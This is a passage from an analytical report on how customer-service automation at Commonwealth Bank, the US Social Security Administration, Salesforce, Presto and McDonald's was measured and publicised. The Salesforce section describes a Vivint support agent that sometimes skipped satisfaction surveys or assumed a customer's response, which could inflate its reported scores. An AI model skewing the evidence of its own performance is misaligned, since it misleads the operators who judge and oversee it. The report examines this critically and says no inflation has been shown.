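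The reports also had to reach someone who could make the bank respond. The union says it went to the Commission because the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes. The bank reversed the cuts less than three months after launching the bot, while Klarna took more than a year to reverse course. Even so, Julia Angrisano, the union's national secretary, thinks staff's consultation rights are too weak for technological change on this scale. She told MPA that the consultation clauses in workplace agreements were "no longer fit for purpose".

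### What the bank did next

The bank soon dropped 11 more planned cuts, including five in roles that dealt with brokers and five in consumer finance, according to the Finance Sector Union's *Another 11 CBA roles saved, redundancy dispute continues*. Nobody reported a link between those roles and the bot. At the bank's annual meeting in October 2025, Sullivan told its leaders that some of the 45 had been offered different jobs from those they had lost. The chairman, Paul O'Malley, replied, "We made a mistake." The bank does not appear to have published how many of the 45 stayed, or the results of the internal process review it promised in August.

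In February 2026 the bank announced a A$90 million training programme to prepare staff for AI. Its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said the bank had developed the programme with unions. Commonwealth Bank (2026) described the aim as preparing for change over the medium term "rather than big changes in the short term". Commonwealth Bank's *Future workforce* (2026) sets out a scheme that let people whose roles were affected try out a vacant job for four weeks. The same month the bank cut about 300 jobs, most of them in technology, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA cuts 300 jobs following $5 billion profit*.

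Another 276 cuts followed in July. This time the bank named "workflow automation" as one cause, alongside reorganisation and the merging of functions, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA accused of using fake redundancies to offshore more Australian jobs* (2026). The union did not believe the explanation, because the bank was advertising similar roles in India. The bank denied that the redundancies were fake. It has not said how many of the 276 roles automation replaced, so outsiders again cannot check its explanation.

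In September the bank cut 172 more technology roles, which took the union's count for the year past 1,000. That count overstates the number of people who lost their jobs, since the bank said more than 500 of those affected had moved to other positions there, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The heads of Australia's four largest banks were due before a parliamentary committee on 12 and 13 November, and job losses from AI and offshoring were expected to take up much of the hearing. The committee's chair, Ed Husic, suggested that directors' insurance might not cover boards that adopted AI without thinking through the consequences, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

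## The US Social Security Administration's automated phone line

After Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for an audit of waiting times on the US Social Security Administration's national 800 number, the agency's Office of the Inspector General (SSA OIG) recalculated the line's monthly figures for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). It could do this because it had the raw data from the agency's phone system, whereas nobody outside Klarna or the Commonwealth Bank could recalculate the figures those companies gave. The line received about 94 million calls that year. Automation handled 35 million and employees handled 33 million, according to SSA OIG.

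The number of employees available for the national line fell by 13%, from about 4,700 in October 2024 to just over 4,000 in June 2025, while the agency was expanding automation. This is not a clear case of AI replacing staff, because the cuts came from a general restructuring in which the agency offered voluntary departures and early retirement and reassigned other employees. It cut 7,150 positions in all, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Bisignano, Lawmakers Get Testy in Clash Over Social Security*. But Frank Bisignano, who became commissioner in May 2025, used technology to defend the smaller workforce. When a member of Congress raised the record low in staffing, he replied that the agency was also "at an all-time technological high", as KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* reported.

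### From greeting to callback

Since April 2025, a chatbot has greeted callers by asking how it can help. It has answers to 74 common questions. Other automated services on the line can complete a few requests, such as ordering a replacement Medicare card or checking the status of a claim. During business hours, callers can also ask for an employee. If the estimated wait is more than five minutes, the system offers to call them back and keeps their place in the queue. Callers hear an estimate of the wait on hold, but those who accept a callback aren't told how long it will take.

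The agency had worked on such a chatbot under the previous administration but had not released it. Marcela Escobar-Alava, its chief information officer at the time, told KFF Health News that her team wanted to clean up the policy information behind the answers first. One early caller, a former Social Security employee, asked how to prevent overpayments to his son. The bot gave him stock answers to other questions until it malfunctioned and transferred him to a person.

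AARP, an organisation for older Americans, made about 25 test calls in autumn 2025. The bot could not answer some basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and it confused retirement benefits with a separate programme for people on low incomes, according to AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. A legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia said that the bot had hung up on some clients after deciding that it had answered their question, but that it had improved dramatically since its launch. AARP described its test as unscientific, and 25 calls are too few to establish an error rate for a system that takes more than a million a month.

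### How many calls the automation handled

Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal year 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025, according to SSA OIG. Both figures are uncertain because the agency counted automated responses instead of calls until April 2025. A caller who asked about a replacement card and then about the nearest office was counted twice. The auditors accepted the automated counts only from May onwards and did not estimate the error in earlier counts.

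The corrected monthly figures are lower. Bisignano (2025), a table the commissioner sent to Warren, lists 8.4 million self-service calls from May to August 2025, or 2.1 million a month. AARP reported 1.6 million for September. The starting point is also uncertain, because the same table lists 11.2 million for the first eleven months of fiscal year 2024, or about a million a month, not 300,000. The two counts may cover different kinds of automation. If the table is right, automated calls roughly doubled rather than increasing tenfold.

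The faulty count also affects the audit's most quoted finding, that the agency served 65% more callers than the year before. That total combines calls that employees answered with automated calls, including those from the months when the count was faulty. Employees answered 29.6 million calls in the first eleven months, up 15% from 25.6 million.

### Working the average

The agency's average speed of answer counts people who accept the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. In fiscal year 2025, employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who had stayed on hold and reached 23.8 million people by callback. Those on hold waited 59 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited an hour and 51 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. These figures almost reproduce the agency's average:

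(9.3 million × 59 + 23.8 million × 0) ÷ 33.1 million ≈ 17 minutes

Nextgov gave the reported average as 15.9 minutes. Replacing the zero with the real wait for a callback changes the result completely:

(9.3 million × 59 + 23.8 million × 111) ÷ 33.1 million ≈ 96 minutes

Other sources support both waiting times. Bisignano reported waits of 57 minutes on hold and 113 minutes for a callback over the first eleven months of the year. The auditors reported 108.6 minutes for callbacks over the full year, and using that figure would lower the second result to 95.

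The reconstruction is approximate. The agency's official average for the year was 15 minutes, and Nextgov's 15.9 is close to the plain mean of the twelve monthly figures, which weights quiet and busy months equally. The 59 minutes may have the same flaw. The calculation also leaves out the time callers spent on hold before accepting a callback, which the agency's average includes.

Because of the zeros, the average can fall while everyone waits longer, as happened between 2024 and 2025. Every row of this table except the last comes from Bisignano. The last row is the average of the two waits, weighted by the number of callers in each group.

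| | October 2023 to August 2024 | October 2024 to August 2025 | August 2025 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 29 minutes | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Average wait on hold | 41 minutes | 57 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Average wait for a callback | 71 minutes | 113 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Share of employees' calls handled by callback | 31% | 73% | 62% |
| Average of both waits (calculated) | 50 minutes | 98 minutes | 48 minutes |

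The reported average wait fell by almost half while the actual wait to speak to someone nearly doubled. The reported average fell because many more callers took a callback, and their waits were counted as zero. The actual wait rose mainly because people waited longer both on hold and for callbacks. These longer waits had at least one outside cause. A new law changed the benefits of more than 3 million people, and the number of calls jumped in early 2025. By August, hold and callback waits were both shorter than the previous year's averages. But more people were waiting for callbacks, which take longer, so the combined wait was about the same as before.

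An agency could reasonably report callback waits separately from time on hold. People waiting for a callback can do other things, and many would prefer two hours of that to one hour on hold. But counting the callback wait as zero makes a callback after ten minutes look the same as one after three hours.

### Calls that ended without service

The average also covers only people who got through, so it leaves out any time spent waiting on the 25 million calls that ended without service. In March 2025, people who abandoned the queue had waited 38 minutes on average.

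Besides hang-ups, the agency counted a call as abandoned if the caller missed three callback attempts or if employees had not returned the call by the end of the day, when it cancelled any remaining callbacks. Another 3 million calls got a busy message because the queues were full. The busy rate peaked at 29.4% in March. The 25 million figure counts calls, not people, so someone who got through on the fifth try would account for four of them.

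The published satisfaction figures cover only callers who spoke to an employee. Of those who answered the post-call survey's question about resolution, 87% said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. The survey excluded the 35 million calls that automation handled, slightly more than half of all the calls the agency counted as served. People who had used only the automated service could comment through a form on the agency's website, which covered every kind of service. The agency told the auditors that it also reviewed transcripts of automated calls, but the audit contains no results from those reviews.

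The count of automated calls also doesn't show how many callers got help. According to SSA OIG, the agency recorded a call as abandoned in the automated system if the caller hung up before giving a response or completing a task. It recorded 3.8 million such calls between May and September. Under this rule, a caller who hung up after hearing an irrelevant answer would probably count as served.

### Field office staff on the national line

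In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national line. These employees normally help visitors and process claims. The average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. Time on hold also fell, from 65 minutes to 21, and the wait for a callback fell from 115 minutes to 60, so the improvement did not depend on how the agency treated callbacks.

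Government Executive's *In partisan letter, Bisignano shifts blame on 1-800 call times* reported that Jessica LaPointe, president of the union council that represents field office staff, credited "the infusion of staff, not technology" for the shorter queue. The timing supports her, since the chatbot had already been answering calls for about three months. But demand fell in the same month, from 350,000 calls a day to 306,000. The 24% increase in staff and the 13% drop in calls would both have shortened the queue, and the monthly figures can't separate the two effects.

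The employees could not do their usual work on the days they answered phones. Managers told the auditors they had seen no major problems in field offices, and the auditors did not check. In Bisignano, the share of disability appointments that took place within 28 days falls from 75% in June to 70% in August, while the share for retirement and survivor benefits rises from 42% to 45%. These mixed results over two months show little harm but can't rule it out.

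Only the transfer counts as a reversal in this case. The agency moved its remaining employees to the phones because it had too few people to answer the calls that automation had not handled. It kept the chatbot and did not bring back the people who had left.

### The missing waiting times

The agency itself had published much of this information. In March 2025 it added average hold and callback waits to the performance page of its website, and in April it added live waiting times, updated every two minutes. In July it removed everything except the average speed of answer, figures for automated calls, the total number of callers served and the share of calls answered within certain times. According to KION, a Californian television station, the page for a while gave an average speed of answer of 18.5 minutes just above a chart that contradicted it, showing that fewer than half of calls were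 answered within two hours.

Bisignano told a House hearing that the waiting times were "discouraging" and might put people off calling. In September he wrote to Warren that the page now had 30 kinds of data, compared with 11 under the previous administration. His table shows that the previous administration had not published average hold or callback waits on the page either. The agency had therefore withdrawn measures that had been public for only a few months, but they were the ones that would have shown the public what the headline average left out.

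Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff tested the line by placing 51 calls over six days in June 2025, staying on hold instead of taking callbacks. According to the log her office published, employees answered 19 of the calls after an average of 102 minutes, the line dropped 23, and the callers gave up on the other nine. Nobody answered any call placed after 1 pm. This was a small test by a political opponent of the commissioner, and its average wait was well above the 64.5 minutes on hold that the agency recorded that month. But the agency did not measure dropped calls, so its records could not show whether the staff's experience was unusual.

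The auditors published their report in December and attributed the year's improvement to the new phone platform and the reassigned staff. The Social Security Administration and Warren each said the audit proved them right. In *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*, the agency quoted the auditors' finding that its figures were accurate and said it had cut "the average wait time" to 7 minutes. Warren told Nextgov that Bisignano had "lied about call wait times" and that the true waits were more than three times as long.

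The agency had followed its own definition, but the press release was still wrong because average speed of answer is not the average wait. In September, even callers who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes. The audit contains no evidence of intent, which would be needed to call the release a lie. The critics were right that the public would misunderstand the number, especially when the agency called it a waiting time.

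The auditors may also have calculated a combined wait. *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* (Romig and O'Connor, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that data showing total average waits of 45 minutes to two hours in 2025 were removed from the audit before publication. The low end of that range is close to the 48 minutes calculated above for August.

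### More people on the phones in 2026

The reported average kept falling. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) puts it at 5.6 minutes for fiscal year 2026 as a whole and says automation handled 40% of calls. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* lists targets of 6 minutes for that year and 3 minutes for the next. It also says that nearly 90% of calls in 2025 went through "self-service or convenient callbacks", a figure that groups callers who waited two hours for a callback with those who got an instant answer.

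Some of the claimed improvements depend on the starting point. In an August press release, the Social Security Administration (2026) reported a 98% fall, from 34 minutes in fiscal year 2024 to 0.6 minutes in July 2026. But 34 minutes was the average for only the first seven months of fiscal year 2024. The full-year average was 27.6 minutes, and the monthly average had already dropped to 12 minutes by September 2024, before Bisignano arrived.

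Better evidence comes from the number of calls that people answered, which the callback rule does not affect. Figures that the Social Security Administration prepared for Congress in 2026 compare the first seven months of two fiscal years:

| October to April | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the national line | 58.8 million | 48.3 million |
| National line calls that employees answered | 17.5 million | 22.9 million |
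| National line calls that automation handled | 24.7 million (overcounted) | 13.2 million |
| Field office calls that employees answered | 15.3 million | 11.8 million |
| Field office calls that automation handled | 1.4 million | 5.7 million |

Human service on the national line improved. Employees answered 31% more calls even though fewer people called, and the share of callers who reached an employee rose from 48% to 75%. But field office employees answered 3.6 million fewer calls, which offset about two-thirds of the national line's gain of 5.4 million. Field offices also received fewer calls, so the decline may partly reflect lower demand.

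*Social Security chief touts customer service metrics* (Rep. Larson's office, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the agency had reassigned more than 2,000 employees to the national line and planned to fill 1,000 positions on the phones and in field offices. At a House hearing that month, Representative Don Beyer said that reassigned employees reportedly received three hours of training before taking calls, while earlier groups had apparently received months. LaPointe wrote to the committee that employees were instructed to finish calls within five or six minutes. She also wrote that offices had no consistent system for sorting cases between them, and that this was causing repeat calls. The agency has not published a count of repeat contacts that would test this.

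Representative Judy Chu pressed Bisignano at the hearing about counting callbacks as zero. He answered that the agency measured phone service "the same way every industry does". The latest published callback wait is still the auditors' figure of about 62 minutes for September 2025. Without a newer figure, an average speed of answer of 0.6 minutes is hard to interpret. If a third of callers accepted a callback and waited an hour, while the rest held for 54 seconds, the average speed of answer would be 0.6 minutes and the average wait more than 20. The real wait in July 2026 may have been far shorter, because the system offers callbacks only when it expects a delay of more than five minutes.

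## Salesforce's support agents and the disputed account of a retreat

Salesforce, an American company that makes software for sales and customer service, sells a product called Agentforce. Businesses use it to build AI agents that draw on the customer records they already keep with Salesforce. Around the start of 2025, Salesforce put an Agentforce agent on its own help site, where customers go for help with its software.

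In late August 2025, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the agent had allowed him to cut the support staff by almost half. Four months later, the technology news site The Information reported that Salesforce executives had lost some of their trust in large language models, the text-generating models such agents run on. Together, the two reports make it look as though Salesforce repeated Klarna's reversal. *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that some observers predicted this within days of Benioff's remark.

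### Benioff's figures

On the podcast The Logan Bartlett Show, Benioff said the agent and support staff had each held about 1.5 million conversations with customers over the same period, with about the same customer satisfaction scores. He had cut the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads", as Morgan (2025) reported in *AI Agents Drive 4,000 Job Cuts in Salesforce Support Division*. Support costs had fallen by 17% since the start of the year, according to Shein (2025) in *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs*.

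A 44% cut in staff would normally save more than 17%, although people who left in the summer had already been paid for several months, and the agent costs money to run. The starting headcount is also uncertain. On a results call on 3 September, Benioff said that 6,000, 7,000, 8,000 or 9,000 people had worked in support before Agentforce, "whatever the number is" (transcript in Salesforce, 2025).

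### Similar scores for different work

As at Klarna, equal satisfaction scores don't establish equal quality, because the agent and the staff probably received different cases. Benioff told investors that the agent resolves what it can and people handle the rest. At the 77% resolution rate he gave on the call, the agent failed to resolve about 320,000 of 1.4 million conversations. If all of those customers then went to staff, they accounted for about a fifth of the staff's 1.5 million conversations, and they had all already failed to get help once. If staff get the same ratings from these customers as the agent gets from the easier ones, the staff are probably doing better work.

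The size of the workforce also suggests that the work was different. If Salesforce averaged 7,000 support staff over the nine months, halfway between 9,000 and 5,000, each person handled about 214 of the 1.5 million conversations, or little more than one per working day. Either these were long technical problems or many of the staff spent their time on something else. In both cases, the 1.5 million conversations handled by people took far more labour than 1.5 million short chats would have.

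Benioff gave neither the scores nor the share of customers who answered the survey. He also did not say whether the rating went to the agent or the person when a customer had dealt with both.

### What happened to the 4,000

Headlines reported 4,000 job cuts, but Morgan found no filing or press release that confirmed layoffs on that scale. In response to the coverage, Salesforce said that the agent had reduced the number of support cases, that the company no longer needed to "actively backfill" support engineer roles (replace people who left), and that it had moved hundreds of employees into professional services, sales and customer success. Benioff had similarly said on the podcast that he could now move support staff into sales, according to Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce*.

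These points explain only part of the reduction. "Hundreds" presumably means fewer than 1,000. Klarna's chief executive considers it normal for a fifth of staff to leave each year. At that rate, about 1,200 of the 9,000 would have gone in the eight months that Outlook Business gives for the change. That leaves at least 1,800 people unaccounted for. Staff may have left faster than that, the reduction may have started before 2025, or Salesforce may have dismissed some of them. The company does not appear to have published a breakdown.

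The reply softens Benioff's account but doesn't contradict it. A support engineer who moves into sales avoids a layoff, but the support job is still gone, and both Benioff and the company credited the agent with removing the work. Salesforce had a commercial reason to give the agent credit. On the September call, Benioff presented the company's experience as a model for customers, who he said could reduce their "support heads", earn more and serve people better.

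Mitchell reported that a former employee, in a widely shared LinkedIn post, called Benioff's account a lie and said the AI was "not ready for primetime". This is one person's opinion, given without figures. A comparison with ServiceNow, a rival that also sells AI agents, is more useful. According to Mitchell, observers pointed out that ServiceNow had kept its headcount steady while its AI agents dealt with 75% of queries. How many people a company keeps therefore depends on what else it wants them to do, as well as on the share of queries its agents handle.

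### Model judgement and fixed rules

Aaron Holmes and Kevin McLaughlin of The Information reported in December 2025 that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. One executive, Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice-president of product marketing, said everyone had been more confident in the models a year earlier. Salesforce was adding deterministic automation, which follows fixed rules written in ordinary code.

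Wallstreetcn's *"Illusions" affect "reliability"!* (2025), a summary of the article, gives the technical reasons. Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, Agentforce's chief technology officer, said that a model given more than eight instructions starts to leave some out. Another executive, Phil Mui, had written in October about "drift". For example, an agent helping a customer fill in a form may lose track of the form when the customer asks about something else.

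Both problems come from how a language model works. The model writes its reply piece by piece, choosing each piece from a range of likely continuations. An instruction such as "send a survey at the end of every conversation" is part of the text it works from, along with the customer's messages and its other instructions. The instruction makes a survey likely but doesn't guarantee one, so the model may send it in one conversation and skip it in the next without causing a crash. A coded rule runs outside the model and sends the survey when the software records that a conversation has closed, whatever the model wrote.

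Rare lapses add up when there are many instructions. Suppose a model follows each instruction 99% of the time and its lapses are independent of one another. With ten instructions, the share of conversations in which it follows them all is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

One conversation in ten then contains at least one omission. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, considers that level unacceptable for some customers. "In industries like financial services or healthcare, 90% consistency is not okay," he said in an interview with Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*

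Fixed rules can fail too. A rule runs whenever its condition is met, so a badly chosen condition produces the same mistake every time. If the survey goes out only when a conversation formally closes, customers who leave before then will never receive it. Rules also handle unexpected requests badly, which is a large part of the reason for using a language model. Salesforce's compromise is a feature called Agent Script, in which the model interprets what the customer wants and handles the conversation, while code carries out the steps that must happen in a set order. Thattai gave the example of the recruitment company Adecco, whose agent chats freely with job candidates but must follow an exact procedure to decide whether they qualify.

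Salesforce denied that it was retreating. A spokesperson said the company was only being more intentional about how it used the models, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. Thattai told Morgan that the aim was greater control, and that Salesforce had said from the start that a language model alone was not enough. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) describes the fixed rules as "a step forward" for AI, but also concedes that language models generate likely outcomes, "not guaranteed ones".

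The September call partly supports the company, because it shows that the change was no secret. Three months before the article, Srini Tallapragada, then Salesforce's head of engineering, told investors about customers' engineers caught in a "prompt doom loop", rewriting an agent's instructions again and again. He said Salesforce had responded by building determinism into the product. So the company and The Information agree about the design change but disagree about whether it reflects a loss of confidence. Parulekar's remark suggests that it does, at least in part. Salesforce's account also suits its business, because the company sells the records, workflows and rules that a model supposedly needs around it.

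The Information also suggested that Salesforce had cut back its use of the language model on its own help site. In one exchange that December, the agent answered a request for technical help with a list of links to blog posts instead of asking what was wrong, though a single exchange is weak evidence of a cutback. The spokesperson replied that Salesforce had improved how the agent searched for information and made its answers more specific, and that it expected the number of resolved conversations to grow by 90% in the fiscal year ending in January 2026.

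### The missing surveys at Vivint

One example in The Information's article concerned the reliability of the figures. Vivint, an American home security company, used Agentforce to support its 2.5 million customers and had told the agent to send a satisfaction survey after every interaction. Sometimes the agent did not send it, and the article did not explain why. According to Wallstreetcn, Vivint and Salesforce then set up "deterministic triggers" that sent the survey every time.

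Salesforce has partly confirmed this. Salesforce's *Agentforce helps Vivint deliver seamless customer service day and night*, a customer story written to promote the product, describes the early challenge of making sure that the agent reliably passed customers to a person when they asked, and that it explicitly requested feedback "rather than assuming a response". The story does not mention unsent surveys, and the remedy it describes is better instructions, not a fixed trigger, so it may describe an earlier attempt to fix the same fault, or a different fault. Salesforce also does not say whether "assuming a response" means that the agent merely carried on as though the customer had answered, or that it also recorded a false answer, which would be worse.

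Either fault matters more than an ordinary mistake because the agent was producing part of the evidence Vivint would use to judge it. Surveys that went missing at random would have left Vivint with fewer replies but about the same average score, but if they went missing mostly after bad conversations, the average would rise. That is plausible because an agent is more likely to drift in long, wandering conversations, which are also more likely to annoy customers.

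In this invented example, everyone who receives a survey answers it, but the agent sends surveys after only a quarter of the troubled conversations.

| | Smooth | Troubled | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Satisfied customers | 720 | 80 | 800 (80%) |
| Surveys sent | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| Satisfied customers in the survey | 720 | 20 | 740 (87%) |

The reported score is seven points too high, even though every answer in it is genuine. This can happen without the agent misreporting anything. The other early problem at Vivint could also have improved the figures, because a customer who asks for a person, doesn't get one and gives up counts as contained.

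Nobody has published how many surveys went missing or what kind of conversations they should have followed, so there is no evidence that Vivint's score was inflated. Salesforce reports that the agent resolves 20% of conversations on its own and that chat is among Vivint's best channels for customer satisfaction. If staff finish most of the other chats, they may deserve much of the credit for that score.

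The agent went live with selected customers in June 2025, and The Information first reported the fault in December, so at most six months passed between the start of the fault and its first public report. Salesforce's engineers worked on the early problems by monitoring real conversations and reading session traces, which are logs of each step the agent took. Vivint could have detected the missing surveys more simply, by comparing the number of finished conversations with the number of surveys sent.

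Tallapragada said that Salesforce's staff at first looked at every answer the agent gave on the company's help site and corrected its behaviour by hand. They could not do this for millions of conversations, so Salesforce built a monitoring tool, Command Center, to track its agents' performance.

### More conversations, a lower resolution rate

Salesforce has continued to publish figures for its help agent. The July 2025 figures come from Fortune (2025), and the rest from earnings calls.

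| Date | Conversations so far | Resolved without a person |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1 million | 85% |
| September 2025 | 1.4 million | 77% |
| May 2026 | 4 million | – |
| August 2026 | More than 5 million | 64% |

The resolution rate fell by 21 percentage points in just over a year. Salesforce did not define the rate on these calls, so a stricter definition could account for some of the drop. The agent may also have taken on harder questions, and in mid-2025 it began to work in six more languages. If the September and August rates both cover all conversations to date and use the same definition, the agent resolved about 1.1 million of the first 1.4 million conversations and about 2.1 million, or 59%, of the next 3.6 million. The total number of conversations it resolved still roughly tripled.

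In May 2026 Benioff chose a more flattering measure, saying the agent had "autonomously handled" four million inquiries, twice as many as people were handling (Salesforce transcript, 2026). "Handled" apparently includes conversations that the agent could not finish. At the August rate, it would have resolved about 2.6 million of the four million. The definition of a resolution now affects revenue as well as publicity, because Salesforce sells a version of its help agent for which customers pay per resolution.

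Salesforce's business shows no sign of a retreat from AI. Agentforce's annual recurring revenue reached $1.5 billion in August 2026, Salesforce (2026) told investors, up from the roughly $500 million that Wallstreetcn had reported the previous December. In the quarter it reported on 2 December, the company completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin, whose customer service agent counts a customer's silence as a resolution. It also agreed to buy Cresta, another customer service automation company, for $2.7 billion, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*.

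Salesforce's chief executive says its support staff has shrunk, and the company has moved some decisions in its product from the model to fixed rules. But no published record shows Salesforce rehiring support staff or giving its AI agent less work, so the case does not count as a reversal.

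## Drive-through ordering and the people behind the automation

Salesforce reported how many conversations its help agent resolved without a person. Presto Automation, a California company that sold voice ordering to fast-food chains, reported a similar figure of more than 95% for drive-through orders. That figure did not account for the workers, mostly in the Philippines and India, who were typing in the orders.

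The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, settled its case against Presto with an order that sets out its findings, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings, but its own filings confirm many of them.

### How an order reached the kitchen

Presto began in 2008 with tablets that let diners pay at the table. By 2021 it was preparing to go public and promoting a newer product, Presto Voice, which would greet drivers, take their orders and send the orders to the kitchen. Presto told restaurants that its products would let them operate with fewer staff, according to Presto Automation's *Prospectus Supplement No. 1* (2023), which contains its annual report.

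Presto used the name Presto Voice for two systems. The first came from another company, Hi Auto, and ran at Checkers, Presto's largest voice customer. Presto introduced its own system in September 2022 and supplied it to chains such as Del Taco, Carl's Jr. and Hardee's. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that Presto Voice "eliminat[es] human order taking".

In the original version of Presto's own system, every order went through a person:

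1. The customer spoke, and software turned the speech into text.
2. The text appeared on the screen of a worker far from the restaurant.
3. The worker entered the order.
4. Software turned the confirmation into speech and played it to the customer.

The SEC found that this version could not process an order without the worker. A newer version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, could enter some orders itself, but people still entered about 70% of orders. Presto had 137 full-time employees and 149 contractors that month, and most of the contractors were these off-site workers. Among its competitive strengths, Presto listed that customers were "unaware of the human oversight".

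### What the non-intervention rate counted

Presto's main measure was the "non-intervention rate", the share of orders that restaurant staff did not have to take over. Presto Automation's *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to investors, explains that the rate did not account for work done by off-site workers. An order that a worker in Manila typed from start to finish therefore counted as a success.

This measure made sense for restaurant managers because it showed how often an employee had to pick up the headset. But Presto also gave it to investors, who wanted to know how good the AI was, and used its name interchangeably with "automated order completion". One analyst who covered Presto's shares took both terms to mean that no human was involved.

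The figures for Presto's own system look very different once the off-site workers are included.

| | Orders that restaurant staff did not take over | Orders that off-site workers did not enter |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | More than 95% (claimed) | None |
| December 2023 | 85% on average | About 30% at pilot sites, none elsewhere |
| March 2024 | – | About 46% at pilot sites, none elsewhere |

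The last row comes from Presto Automation's *Form 10-Q* (2024), a quarterly report. The newer version was then running at 55 restaurants, and Presto's own system was live at 163. If all the restaurants took the same number of orders, the share that the AI entered across the whole network was:

(55 × 46%) ÷ 163 ≈ 16%

Even for those orders, a person watched and could correct the AI.

Presto had also reported completion rates of 95% to 99% at Checkers, using numbers from Hi Auto that it had not verified. The SEC found that Presto's executives knew Hi Auto's system also had some human support but did not know how much.

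### How hidden help improves the figures

Suppose a restaurant takes 1,000 orders. The software enters 300 by itself, off-site workers enter 550 and restaurant staff take over 150. The non-intervention rate is 85%, although the software entered only 30% of the orders by itself. If the workers entered all 850, the rate would still be 85%. The rate measures how well the software and the workers do together, so it can't show what would happen if the vendor withdrew the workers.

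Hidden help also conceals mistakes, because a worker can correct an order before the customer hears it:

errors that reach customers = software's error rate × share of errors the worker misses

If the software gets 20% of orders wrong and the worker correcting them misses one error in ten, customers notice mistakes in 2% of orders. If the software's error rate then rises to 30%, customers notice mistakes in 3%. A restaurant that checks bags at the window would see errors rise by one percentage point when the software's error rate had risen by ten. In January 2022, one Presto executive told another that with people involved, accuracy was "not a major concern".

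The cost of the off-site workers is hard to see because the restaurant pays a fee and the vendor pays the workers. Presto included their pay in a broad category with items such as product support, so investors could not calculate the labor cost of an order. In December 2023, Presto expected annual revenue of $17.6 million from 1,270 restaurants by the end of 2024, or about $13,900 each. That is $38 a day, or roughly $2.40 an hour for a restaurant open 16 hours. As a rough illustration, a worker at a hypothetical cost of $5 an hour would have to cover more than two restaurants at once before Presto made any money. The fee for Presto's own system was probably higher than this average, which includes Checkers, where Hi Auto received most of the money. Still, Presto expected to make a profit at restaurant level only once half of all orders needed no off-site worker, according to Presto Automation's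 *Prospectus Supplement* (2023).

A restaurant could therefore use less of its own labour while the service still depended on human workers. Some of the work had moved abroad, and Presto's investors were paying part of the cost.

Presto defended the arrangement as common in the industry. The workers kept orders accurate, and their corrections provided data for training the software. Presto expected to need them less over time, and the rise from 30% to 46% at pilot sites gives some support to that expectation. The problem was Presto's claim that the humans were gone, rather than its use of human help.

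### Who knew about the workers

Presto's executives already knew about the problem. In October 2022 one of them told colleagues not to use the term "automation rate" with customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023 another objected that Presto was advertising accuracy above 95% to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work". Several other senior executives raised similar concerns. Nobody at the company was formally responsible for checking that its filings were accurate, and Presto had an incentive to leave the claims alone because it was raising money from investors. It raised about $50 million when it went public in September 2022 and another $9.5 million the following May.

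As late as August 2023, Presto said its system took more than 95% of orders "without any human intervention", as Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* later pointed out. Presto changed its account only after learning that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it disclosed its use of off-site workers. In November it said that more than 70% of orders needed them, and in December it said that this applied only to the pilot sites and that 100% of orders needed them everywhere else.

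By then Del Taco had decided not to go ahead with the product. Presto gave no reason for the decision, so it may have had nothing to do with the workers. The SEC's case was about investors, and its order does not establish how much the restaurants knew.

In 2024 Presto Automation introduced "Pure AI", a version of its drive-through ordering software that passed difficult orders straight to restaurant staff instead of to the off-site workers who used to handle them. The company promised that restaurant staff would still have to step in less often than before, which would require much better software.

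Presto was running out of money by this time, partly because its older tablet business was ending. A venture capital group bought its assets in December 2024 and put in $18 million, according to *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix, Aims to Dominate Restaurant Drive-Thru Voice* (Mira, 2025). The SEC settled the following month without a fine, after considering the company's finances.

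### Errors that customers could hear

McDonald's began testing voice ordering in 2021, the year it sold its technology unit, McD Tech Labs, to IBM. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the trial reached more than 100 restaurants. Customers complained, and many posted videos of the system misunderstanding them, including one on TikTok in 2023, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*.

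In June 2024 McDonald's told its franchisees, who run most of its restaurants, that it would switch the system off by 26 July. The email, which Restaurant Business obtained, mentioned "successes to date" and said the company was making the change because it wanted to explore voice ordering "more broadly". Insiders told CNBC that the system had trouble with some accents, and analysts said franchisees found it "underwhelming", The Independent reported. McDonald's does not appear to have published an accuracy figure, so the videos are the best-known evidence of the problem, and nobody outside the company can judge how large it was.

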